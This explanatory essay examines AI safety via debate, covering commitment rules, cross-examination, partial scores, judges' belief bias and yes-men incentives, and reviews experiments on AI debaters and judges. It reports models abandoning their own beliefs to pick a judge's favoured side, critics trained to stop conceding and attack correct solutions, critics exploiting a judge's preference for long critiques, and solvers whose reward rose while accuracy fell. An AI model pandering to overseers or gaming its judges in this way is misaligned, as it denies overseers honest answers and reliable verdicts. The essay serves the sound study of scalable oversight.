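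The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gives some idea of how much a debater gains by not committing to an answer. In one version, the debater arguing against the correct digit did not have to name a wrong one in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The correct digit's share of wins then fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four.

To keep Alice from changing her answer to a mathematics problem, Kenton and colleagues tell the judge to consider only whether her original answer is correct. The judge can give only two verdicts, so Alice can't answer that she doesn't know. The judge is also told to count a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, because Alice might have made the theorem up. This means Alice can lose with a correct answer if she doesn't prove a theorem she relies on.

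A debater who has committed to an answer can still change the argument for it. Barnes and colleagues introduced structured debates to prevent this kind of evasion. Both debaters set out their claims at the same time, within 250 characters, before raising objections. A debater could either concede an objection and add it to the argument, or contest it and risk losing the whole debate, because the debate might narrow to that objection alone. To make the test harder, the researchers let the debater with the wrong answer choose which contested objection to pursue.

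Even so, a debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims so far better supported, so that an opponent could dispute the inference itself. They also had debaters argue over which of two answers was better rather than whether a statement was true, since a statement like "the king of France is bald" is hard to call true or false. Finally, a debater had to give up a small part of its score to choose what to debate next, which discouraged debaters from returning repeatedly to the same question.

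Ambiguous words were harder to deal with. The judge can't simply penalize them, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will use them too. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose Bob claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four. If "between" includes 5, the second range does contain two primes, but Bob has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the range contains only 7, so the claim of two is false. Bob can wait to see which part of the argument Alice attacks, then choose the meaning that saves that part.

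Cross-examination takes this choice away from Bob. The system saves a copy of him as he was when he made the claim, and Alice can later ask the copy what "between" means. The copy has to answer without knowing which part of the argument is under attack. Alice can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the answers agree, she attacks whichever part of the argument they make false. If they disagree, she shows the judge the contradiction. She can also show the judge an evasive answer, which makes it harder for Bob to rely on the claim later. The questioning happens outside the debate, so the judge reads only what she quotes.

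In theory, cross-examination lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle any problem in the class NEXP, where the supporting argument may be exponentially long. Bob can't write out such an argument for the judge, but if Alice can ask a copy of him for any detail, he has to decide on every detail in advance or risk contradicting himself.

People can't copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes for copies in human debates. In one, each debater has a partner. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner then tries to guess which answer came from Bob's partner, and a correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this version. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge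 even if it suspects nothing.

AI debaters can be copied, but this causes a different problem. Bob does best when his copies agree with him but Alice can't predict his answers. Since Alice is a copy of the same model, she can predict anything about Bob that his own copies can. Barnes and colleagues suspected this game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. They also thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still get past the questioning.

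Even when cross-examination works, it only keeps Bob's answers consistent, and they may still differ from what he believes. He can work out the most defensible answers before he makes his claims and repeat them whenever Alice asks. If she asks how confident he is, every copy of him can say 60%, whether or not he believes it.

### Partial scores and undecided judges

In Go, a player who is behind often starts a large fight. This usually worsens the final score but gives the player some chance of winning, and only winning counts. Irving and colleagues expected the same behaviour in debate. A losing debater might look for a subtle argument that could prove important, which would be useful, or it might mislead the judge. They suggested letting the judge give Alice any score between −1 and 1, with Bob receiving the opposite.

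Suppose Alice would score −0.2 by arguing honestly. A bluff would give her a 30% chance of scoring 0.1 and a 70% chance of scoring −0.9. If only winning counts, she should bluff, because honest argument would lose. With partial scores, the bluff averages −0.6, so she does better to argue honestly.

It isn't clear how to get such precise scores from people, but Irving and colleagues note that inconsistent verdicts can have the same effect. If 40 out of 100 judges would side with Alice and one of the 100 is picked at random to decide the debate, her average reward is −0.2. They also suggest majority votes to reduce the influence of individual judges' biases. But if all 100 judges voted, Alice would be certain to lose, so she would have even more reason to plead ignorance.

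Partial scores may also help with training. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater never misleads, so any debater caught misleading them should lose. They worried that a debater who became less dishonest, but not completely honest, might then get no reward for improving. However, a judge who gives partial credit may reward answers close to what the judge already believes. In the shortest version of the four-fact example, the winning answer was the judge's starting belief.

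The rules must also cover what happens when the judge can't decide. Letting an unrefuted argument stand, as in the physics debates, favours confusing arguments, while rejecting fragile ones, as in prover-estimator debate, excludes some true answers. A draw, which some experimenters have allowed, avoids both outcomes but gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to confuse the judge. Barnes and colleagues worried that dishonest debaters would force draws by causing delay and confusion. This is another reason to require a debater who pleads ignorance to defend that plea successfully.

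Judges can reduce the number of undecided cases by choosing their rules carefully. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who announces in advance each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments the debaters could make. The debaters care only about winning, but they can't fake their evidence. In the main example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have more often coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one answer and 8 the other. The politician has time to check only four examples from each of two opposed economists. Both economists can supply four, so the politician learns nothing when they do.

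The politician can learn more by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The preference has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that satisfy it. A more systematic rule ranks all possible sets of four examples at random and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. In general, even finding out whether there is a rule that would always pick the right side is computationally very hard. The random ranking also assumes that the right side has more examples, so an economist whose case rested on one decisive study would usually lose.

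## Retreating to answers the judge already accepts

A debater that expects to lose if it defends the answer it believes can give the answer the judge already accepts, rather than hedging or saying it doesn't know.

Suppose the town clerk has no laboratory report this time but has always thought the south well was dirty, and starts 90% sure that it made people ill. The odds on the east well are therefore 1 to 9. Alice has good evidence for the east well, and each of her statements doubles those odds, while each of Bob's statements for the south well divides them by 1.5. After three statements each, the clerk gives the east well a probability of only 21%, so Alice loses. It would take eight statements each for her to win. If the clerk had started with no opinion, one each would have been enough.

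Even if Bob presented no evidence, Alice would need four statements to overcome the clerk's opinion. She therefore does better to say "south" too, which gives her an even chance of winning if Bob says the same. The clerk then hears nothing about the east well and may take the agreement as confirmation. Similarly, in the shortest version of feature debate, both debaters named the judge's starting belief although they could see it was wrong.

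### Belief bias

This clerk has a strong opinion but weighs new evidence correctly, which people often fail to do. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than by its logic. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water, roses need water, and so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, which makes it easy to miss that it doesn't follow. The mistake is obvious if we replace "roses" with "dogs".

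Belief bias is harder to overcome than a strong opinion. Suppose the clerk discounts evidence against the south well, so that each of Alice's statements multiplies the odds on the east well by 1.4 instead of 2, while Bob's statements keep their full effect. Every exchange then lowers those odds, so a longer debate makes Alice's position worse.

Irving and colleagues also point out that a debate follows a single line of argument, so the debaters spend no time on premises they both accept. Alice's case might depend on the illness taking ten days to appear. If Bob knows this is true, he won't dispute it, so neither of them will defend it. But a clerk who doesn't believe it will still reject her conclusion.

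Irving and colleagues think that above some level of judging skill, only the debaters' ability would limit what debate can do in practice. They suggest five remedies in case people fall short of that level. The simplest is a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. This works if the judges' mistakes are independent and each judge is right more often than not. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. But if a common prejudice means that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time.

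Another remedy is to give more weight to better judges. Trainers could identify them by comparing judges' verdicts with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, or by testing judges separately. In earlier psychological studies, measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how much belief bias people showed. People who were good at thinking of alternative versions of an argument's premises also showed less belief bias.

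Trainers could also change the instructions or the setting. Instructions to focus on what is known, rather than on what they believe, have raised people's scores on science tests. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and one experiment found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias. The last two remedies are to teach people to judge better and to identify the questions they can't judge confidently. Identifying them might be enough even if nothing else worked, because an overseer could then avoid those questions.

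Debaters trained to win would also learn to influence the judge's bias. Irving and colleagues note that this would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

### Employees who agree with the boss

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes the mechanism roughly as follows:

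1. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best setting for a machine.
2. An employee can investigate, and harder work gives a more accurate estimate.
3. The boss has a rougher estimate of the same number, and nobody will ever learn more than these two estimates.
4. To encourage hard work, the boss pays the employee more the closer the employee's report is to the boss's own estimate.
5. The employee can then earn more by finding out what the boss thinks.

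The payment in step 4 rewards careful work when the employee knows nothing about the boss's opinion. Both estimates depend on the true number, so careful work brings hers closer to the boss's on average. If her tests point to 100, then 100 is also her best guess of what the boss thinks, and she reports it. But if a colleague tells her that the boss is thinking of 60, she does best to report something close to 60. The boss then sees the two figures agree and becomes more confident, although the report mostly repeats the boss's own opinion.

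Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without such incentive pay, because employees then have less reason to distort their reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get employees to both work hard and report truthfully. So Prendergast's result does not show that every reward based on a supervisor's opinion must produce yes-men.

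A debate differs from this model because the debaters compete and can show evidence, but competition alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins found that employees competing for promotion can also agree excessively with their supervisor when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives later. A short debate before an opinionated judge meets both conditions.

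Advisers can favor answers the judge already accepts even when they care about more than pay. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who recommends one of several projects to someone who can also reject them all. The adviser shares that person's preferences but ignores the benefits of rejecting everything. If rejection is moderately attractive, the adviser tends to recommend the project that looks better, even when another would be better for both of them.

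Under the yes-men model, bosses should hide their own estimate until the last possible moment. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions clear, and suggests that they may want to show dominance or to impress their own superiors with a team that agrees. A judge in an AI debate has less reason to reveal an opinion, but hiding it is also harder, because a debater trained on thousands of verdicts can learn what judges usually believe without hearing anything from the current judge.

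### When people know their audience's views

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested what people do when they expect to justify their opinions to someone. They asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered confidentially. Others expected to explain their answers to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal or conservative, or did not describe at all. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards.

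Among those who wrote down their thoughts first, people who knew their audience's views gave answers closer to those views. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, the average was 4.80 for confidential answers, 5.49 for a liberal audience and 4.37 for a conservative one. People who did not know their audience's views hardly changed their answers. They considered more objections to their own position, and their thoughts were more complex, scoring 2.05 compared with 1.56 for people who answered confidentially.

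Those who stated their position first did not shift significantly towards the audience. But when they expected to justify their position, they thought in simpler terms than people who answered confidentially, and they mostly looked for reasons why they were right. Debate also requires debaters to commit to an answer early. If AI debaters responded as these people did, this commitment would stop them from drifting towards the judge's view during the debate but would also make them less self-critical.

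Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity to be automatic, but the shift appeared only when people had time to think first, and it shrank when the analysis controlled for their written thoughts. The researchers concluded that people had tried to see the issue from the audience's side and had partly adopted that view, so their beliefs changed along with their stated answers.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Hall (2015) notes in a later review that researchers have found both reductions and increases in bias. The Association for Psychological Science reproduces a passage from *The Atlantic* in which researchers report that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability make people think more self-critically. *Do the Right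 Thing* describes a simulated meeting of advertising professionals, rather than the usual student participants, in which accountability could lead them to emphasize information that was acceptable to their audience over the most accurate information.

Training on human ratings can give language models a similar incentive. Sharma and colleagues analyzed about 15,000 pairs of answers and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%, according to *PARROT* (2025). But work by Shapira and Benade, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), shows that this training can make models more or less agreeable, depending on the bias in the ratings.

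### Models that choose a side

In October 2025, Carro and colleagues tested whether AI debaters would give up their own view to suit a judge. They collected 300 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times and again in different words. They discarded any question where a model's answer changed with the wording, and treated the answers to the remaining 145 as the models' beliefs.

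Next, the researchers told each model that it would debate the question and should try to win, described the judge, and asked which side it wanted. They wrote each description to conflict with the model's belief. For example, when a model had put duty above retribution, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own, but rarely left their own side when they were given no description of the judge. The difference was highly significant both in debate and in consultancy, where the model has no opponent.

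Expecting an opponent did not have a consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned their own side more often in consultancy, which is what we would expect if an opponent discourages switching, but the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate. None of the models had been trained in these debates, so the experiment shows how they behave when told to persuade a particular judge, but not what they would learn from winning and losing.

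Carro and colleagues then had the models argue both sides of every question. All four had higher persuasiveness ratings when they argued for what they believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments, it generally found those against the debater's belief clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that models may elaborate more when they argue against their beliefs, as people sometimes do when they lie.

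The experiment can't show that retreating to the judge's side is a losing strategy. The debaters' instructions described a vindictive judge, but the actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no assigned personality and was told to be objective. Haiku also seems to have favored certain answers. It judged each question 24 times in the main format, with different debaters and orders of presentation, and on average chose the same side 84.5% of the time. The debaters shared many values, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise. If Haiku shared them too, the answers the debaters believed were often the ones it already accepted, which would explain some of those answers' advantage.

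### Whether judges correct their beliefs

A year later, the same team studied the judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s was only about exploratory research on them.

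Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two claims in three turns of up to 100 words each, without knowing what the judge believed. The 507 human participants chose a claim before and after the debate or consultancy. Some judged alone and others discussed the debate in small groups or with two AI models. The researchers also calculated what majority votes would have decided, with votes counted equally or weighted by each judge's stated confidence.

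| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate with majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
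| Debate with confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The improvements were statistically significant for debate before a single judge and for both kinds of vote. The single judges started below 50%, so part of their gain only brought them up to chance. The vote results support the first of Irving and colleagues' remedies. Discussion added little to what people had already learned from the debate.

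The results also offer some support for leaving questions unanswered when the judge is unsure. Among the judges who saw a debate on their own claim, alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right afterwards. Of the 27.6% who said they were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. An overseer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would lose most of the answers.

AI judges did less well. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to only 20.2%. These models may partly have been following the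 instruction to hold a belief, so they are an imperfect substitute for a judge who is sincerely mistaken.

The majority on a panel of AI judges can also put pressure on a judge. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges gave up correct answers more often (25.8%) than wrong ones (17.7%). Requiring the panel to agree made its decisions significantly worse.

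Discussion improved panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Minority judges on these panels gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. Panels of seven copies of the same model did not improve. More judges therefore help little if they all judge alike, as the calculation for majority votes suggests.

Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters their claims, so one debater always argued for the truth. If the debaters could choose, both might take the false claim, and the judge would never hear the argument that corrected so many of the human judges.

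### When an opponent can break a false consensus

There is a good reason to expect debaters not to settle on a false answer. If Alice and Bob both say "south", each wins half the time. If Bob could win more than half the time by saying "east" against Alice's "south", he would switch, and Alice would have to switch too. A false consensus thus gives an opponent something to gain by exposing it. Ordinary training on human ratings has no opponent to do this. The argument works only under several conditions:

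- Bob has a better answer and knows that the received one is weak.
- He can bring the judge past even odds before his statements run out.
- The judge accepts the premises that both debaters take for granted, and does not discount unwelcome evidence too heavily.
- The rules do not make agreement much safer than disagreement.
- Bob tries the better answer often enough during training to learn how to defend it.

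The human judges in the 2026 experiment sided with the truth in 57.6% of debates, so on average a debater would gain by arguing for it. But this average includes judges who already held the right view. If the judge were Claude Sonnet 4 and it held a false belief, a debater arguing for the truth would win about 8% of the time. A debater who knew the judge's belief would win far more often by agreeing with it.

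The rules matter because they set the penalty for losing. As with pleas of ignorance, a heavier penalty means Bob needs a better chance of winning before he should risk disagreement. In *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity*, Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020) derive a related result for people who are evaluated by others, in which possible punishment encourages conformity and possible reward encourages dissent.

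The last condition can fail even when the better answer would eventually win. Suppose it wins 60% of debates when Bob argues for it skilfully but only 20% when he argues clumsily. He starts out clumsy, so at first he does worse by disagreeing than by agreeing, and training discourages him from disagreeing before he becomes skilful at it. Assigning one debater to argue against the received answer would give that debater practice and ensure that the judge hears the case against it.

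Debaters can also disagree too much. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe people who defy instructions in order to look talented. This can work when only they know how accurate their information is. A judge who enjoys seeing common opinion overturned might similarly reward a debater for attacking correct answers.

A debater who retreats to common opinion does no harm when that opinion is right, as it often is. Suppose the accepted answer is wrong on 10 questions out of 100. A debater finds the true answer to 8 of these but also wrongly rejects the accepted answer on 9 of the other 90. If it gives up its own view in all 17 cases, the overseer loses 8 true answers and avoids 9 false ones. A more reliable debater might find the same 8 true answers and wrongly reject only one accepted answer. If it retreated, the overseer would lose 8 true answers and avoid only one false one. Retreat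 therefore does the most damage when the debaters know much more than the judge, which is the situation debate is meant for.

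## Experiments on what debaters know and what they can get accepted

When debaters know more than the judge, the damage depends on how much of that knowledge they can get the judge to accept. Researchers can measure this on questions they already know the answers to, by comparing what a model can work out on its own with what a judge concludes after listening to it.

### Learning to classify and learning to convince

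The most direct comparison comes from the Google DeepMind experiment in which a solver and a critic argue over mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues noticed that the critic's reward stopped rising early in training, and they wanted to know whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They therefore trained critics separately, this time using the correct answers. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model supplied the solutions and did not change. The problems resembled those of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Critics earned their reward in one of two ways:

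- Classifying: the critic says whether the solution is right, and earns a reward if the answer key agrees.
- Convincing: the critic argues before a judge, and earns a reward if the judge reaches the correct verdict. The judge is a weaker model that learns nothing from the debates.

The critic trained to classify solutions learned to do so reasonably well, including on problems it had not trained on. The reward of the critic trained to convince the judge rose only slowly. Both critics started from the same model, so that model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but had great difficulty learning to make the judge see the difference. Guan and Hou could not tell whether the estimator in their experiment failed because of its incentives or because it lacked ability. Here, the classification results show that the model could acquire the ability.

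They do not show how much knowledge was lost. Kenton and colleagues warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable, because a perfect classifier always gets the full reward, while a critic with perfect arguments gets less if the judge ignores some of them.

The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn much from, or that the judge may have changed its initial view too rarely. They left the cause to future work, but the second problem would slow learning. Suppose the judge adopts the critic's view in half of all debates and otherwise keeps its initial view. Arguing for the true verdict instead of the false one then raises the critic's chance of a reward by 50 percentage points. If the judge adopts the critic's view in only a tenth of debates, the difference is 10 points, and the critic needs roughly 25 times as many debates to detect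 it. Averaging several verdicts reduces noise, but it doesn't help when the judge keeps its initial view, because the verdict is the same every time.

The convincing task was also harder in itself. The critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and Kenton and colleagues think it is much harder to lead a judge to the truth after a flawed solution than to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. The judge also had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so a critic that proves a step wrong has not shown that the answer is wrong. The judge may have to solve the problem again to check the answer.

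### Training a solver against a critic

The debate training in the main experiment did not use the answer key. One model learned to be both solver and critic, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training a solver alone with the same judge, and with training a solver on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit.

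The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. On problems held back from training, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with true answers. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having true answers. The result with true answers comes from one training run, the result without a critic from three, and the result with a critic from four.

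The difference after the peak matters more, because a trainer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop at the right moment. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, where 1 means every verdict is right and 0 means the verdicts carry no information. Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy dropped, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

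The critic became less candid during training. One version of its instructions told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early on, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It behaved just like a critic told to present the strongest evidence against the solver, because both received more reward for every vote against the solution, even if the solution was correct. The same model can learn to recognise correct solutions, so the critic may have attacked some that it could have recognised as correct. The researchers did not ask the critic for its own opinion, so we can't tell how many.

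Rewards also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as a solver with ordinary instructions.

The same experiments suggest that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. When the reward was based on the true answers, the solver did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the judge set the reward. Their explanation is that a judge tends to make the same errors on all questions, while a mathematical skill helps with only some of them.

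In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this, and the solver's accuracy was similar under all three. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless trainers restrict them. But a word limit also makes real mistakes harder to explain. If a subtle error takes 300 words to explain to a weaker judge, a critic that has found it must leave out at least half of the explanation or be penalised.

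In other preliminary runs, the researchers allowed draws or used a critic that did not learn alongside the solver. Neither version did better than training without a critic, and some runs did worse. These runs give no sign that allowing draws helps, though a judge could use a draw when it can't follow an argument.

Letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with the ordinary judge but helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its verdicts under fifty words. A reply then improved both the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy, which rose almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge.

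Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment from about the same time, in which the model had nearly mastered the problems before training began. The solver also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. A solver can improve even as the judge's verdicts get worse, provided that correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise found that models easily learn to exploit AI judges of mathematics that have not been specially trained to judge.

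### When the judge uses what the critic knows

A critic can sometimes convey almost everything it knows to the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the whole problem. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and it recorded its position before the arguments began. None of the models were trained as part of the experiment.

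The baseline was a version of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer and has no critic. The researchers scored the judge from 0 to 100 using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
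|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, although the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The small changes in the last two pairs could be due to chance.

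In the three successful pairs, the critic classified answers better than the judge did from the answer alone. After reading the critic's argument, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so it gained most of the critic's advantage. Judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong answers, and the share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. These gains all came from the critic's opening message. After further rounds, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

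In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better at classifying than the judge alone, so it could add little. These judges also checked less when a critic was present. They summarised the critic's objection and treated it as evidence without checking whether it was true. Both problems occurred in both pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A judge that believed a better critic without checking might also have scored well, because these critics weren't rewarded for misleading it.

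All five stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved between 60% and 74% of the problems and classified between 76% and 91% of answers correctly. But this was equally true in the pairs where debate failed. A critic that was better at checking answers than it had been at producing them helped the judge only when it also had an advantage over the judge.

In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and described the pattern differently, writing that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. That capability can't simply be the share of problems the judge solves alone, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles and benefited from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not. With so few pairs of models, more than one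 explanation fits the results.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked at individual arguments more closely. It imitated debate training by selecting among a model's outputs, which takes fewer resources than changing the model. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored each pair. The group could use these scores to calculate what would happen if the solver offered the best of several solutions and the critic offered the most damaging of several critiques.

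Adding a critic generally made the winning solutions more accurate, but choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average. On the programming questions where choosing them did help, the stronger critiques contained a counterexample, an input that the critic had worked out would make the program give the wrong result.

One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critique called the formula wrong, but all its small worked examples seemed to agree with the formula, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. According to a stronger critique, the average for a central point with two neighbours is 4 steps, whereas the formula gives 6. The judge then gave the program a 0% chance of being correct.

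The correct average is 5. The walker reaches one neighbour in a single step, then needs an average of two attempts, each two steps long, to reach the other. So both the program and the counterexample that convinced the judge were wrong. In this case, the judge seems to have given more weight to whether the number was definite than to whether it was correct.

On another programming question, even the best critiques failed to produce an input that broke the program, and selecting them made the results worse. The critic's instructions forbade it to concede, so it would have called even a correct program wrong. We therefore can't conclude that it knew this program was wrong but couldn't prove it. The critics also couldn't think privately, and they often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

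### Separating what debaters believe from what they argue

Most of these experiments use the answer key as a proxy for what the debater knows. This works reasonably well when a model classifies solutions without a judge, but it doesn't show what a debater believes in a particular debate. A critic that attacks a correct solution may be mistaken, or it may recognize that the solution is correct and attack it anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask the critic for its view when its reward did not depend on the judge.

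An older experiment with people came closer to recording both. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debaters had the full text and could show the judge short quotations, which the system verified. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers then looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts, of which there were only about 25 in each format. One verdict could have several causes, and the most common were these:

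| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in debates | Share of wrong verdicts in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the correct answer made poor use of its evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument for the correct answer | 38% | 20% |
| The wrong side played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer | – | 52% |

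In 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the question had a false premise or the official answer was plainly wrong, and in 4% the correct answer required a large inference or guess beyond the text. But nearly half of the correct side's losses involved evidence that the debater could have shown and did not. More skilful debaters would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but their opponents would be more skilful too. In the physics debates discussed earlier, by contrast, a debater sometimes had no good reply.

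At least one debater with the correct answer decided that lying was the best strategy. In about two of the lost debates, the debater defending the correct answer said something false and the opponent exposed it.

After each debate, the debaters also rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it ambiguous 10% of the time, and wrong or probably wrong another 3%. Everyone knew the judge was scored on picking the official answer, so a debater could defend an answer as the one the question's author had in mind while believing it was false. The researchers point out that debaters in a deployed system would have no question's author to appeal to, so they would have to settle an ambiguous question by learning what the judge wants to know.

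Michael and colleagues say they have not shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know. On some questions, both sides' best arguments may be too complex for the judge, and the debate ends in a stalemate. They hope a judge in this position will at least report being unsure. But in their experiment, judges who were more than 90% confident tended to be overconfident.

A simple substitute for an AI debater's belief is the answer it gives when nobody is judging a debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used this substitute in open debate, in which one debater chooses its side. The researchers first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated its answer as the side it would choose to defend. The model's direct answers were correct 88% of the time when it could consult an article, 84% on questions without an article and 71% on questions with images.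 The researchers then compared open debate with open consultancy, in which nobody argues for the other side.

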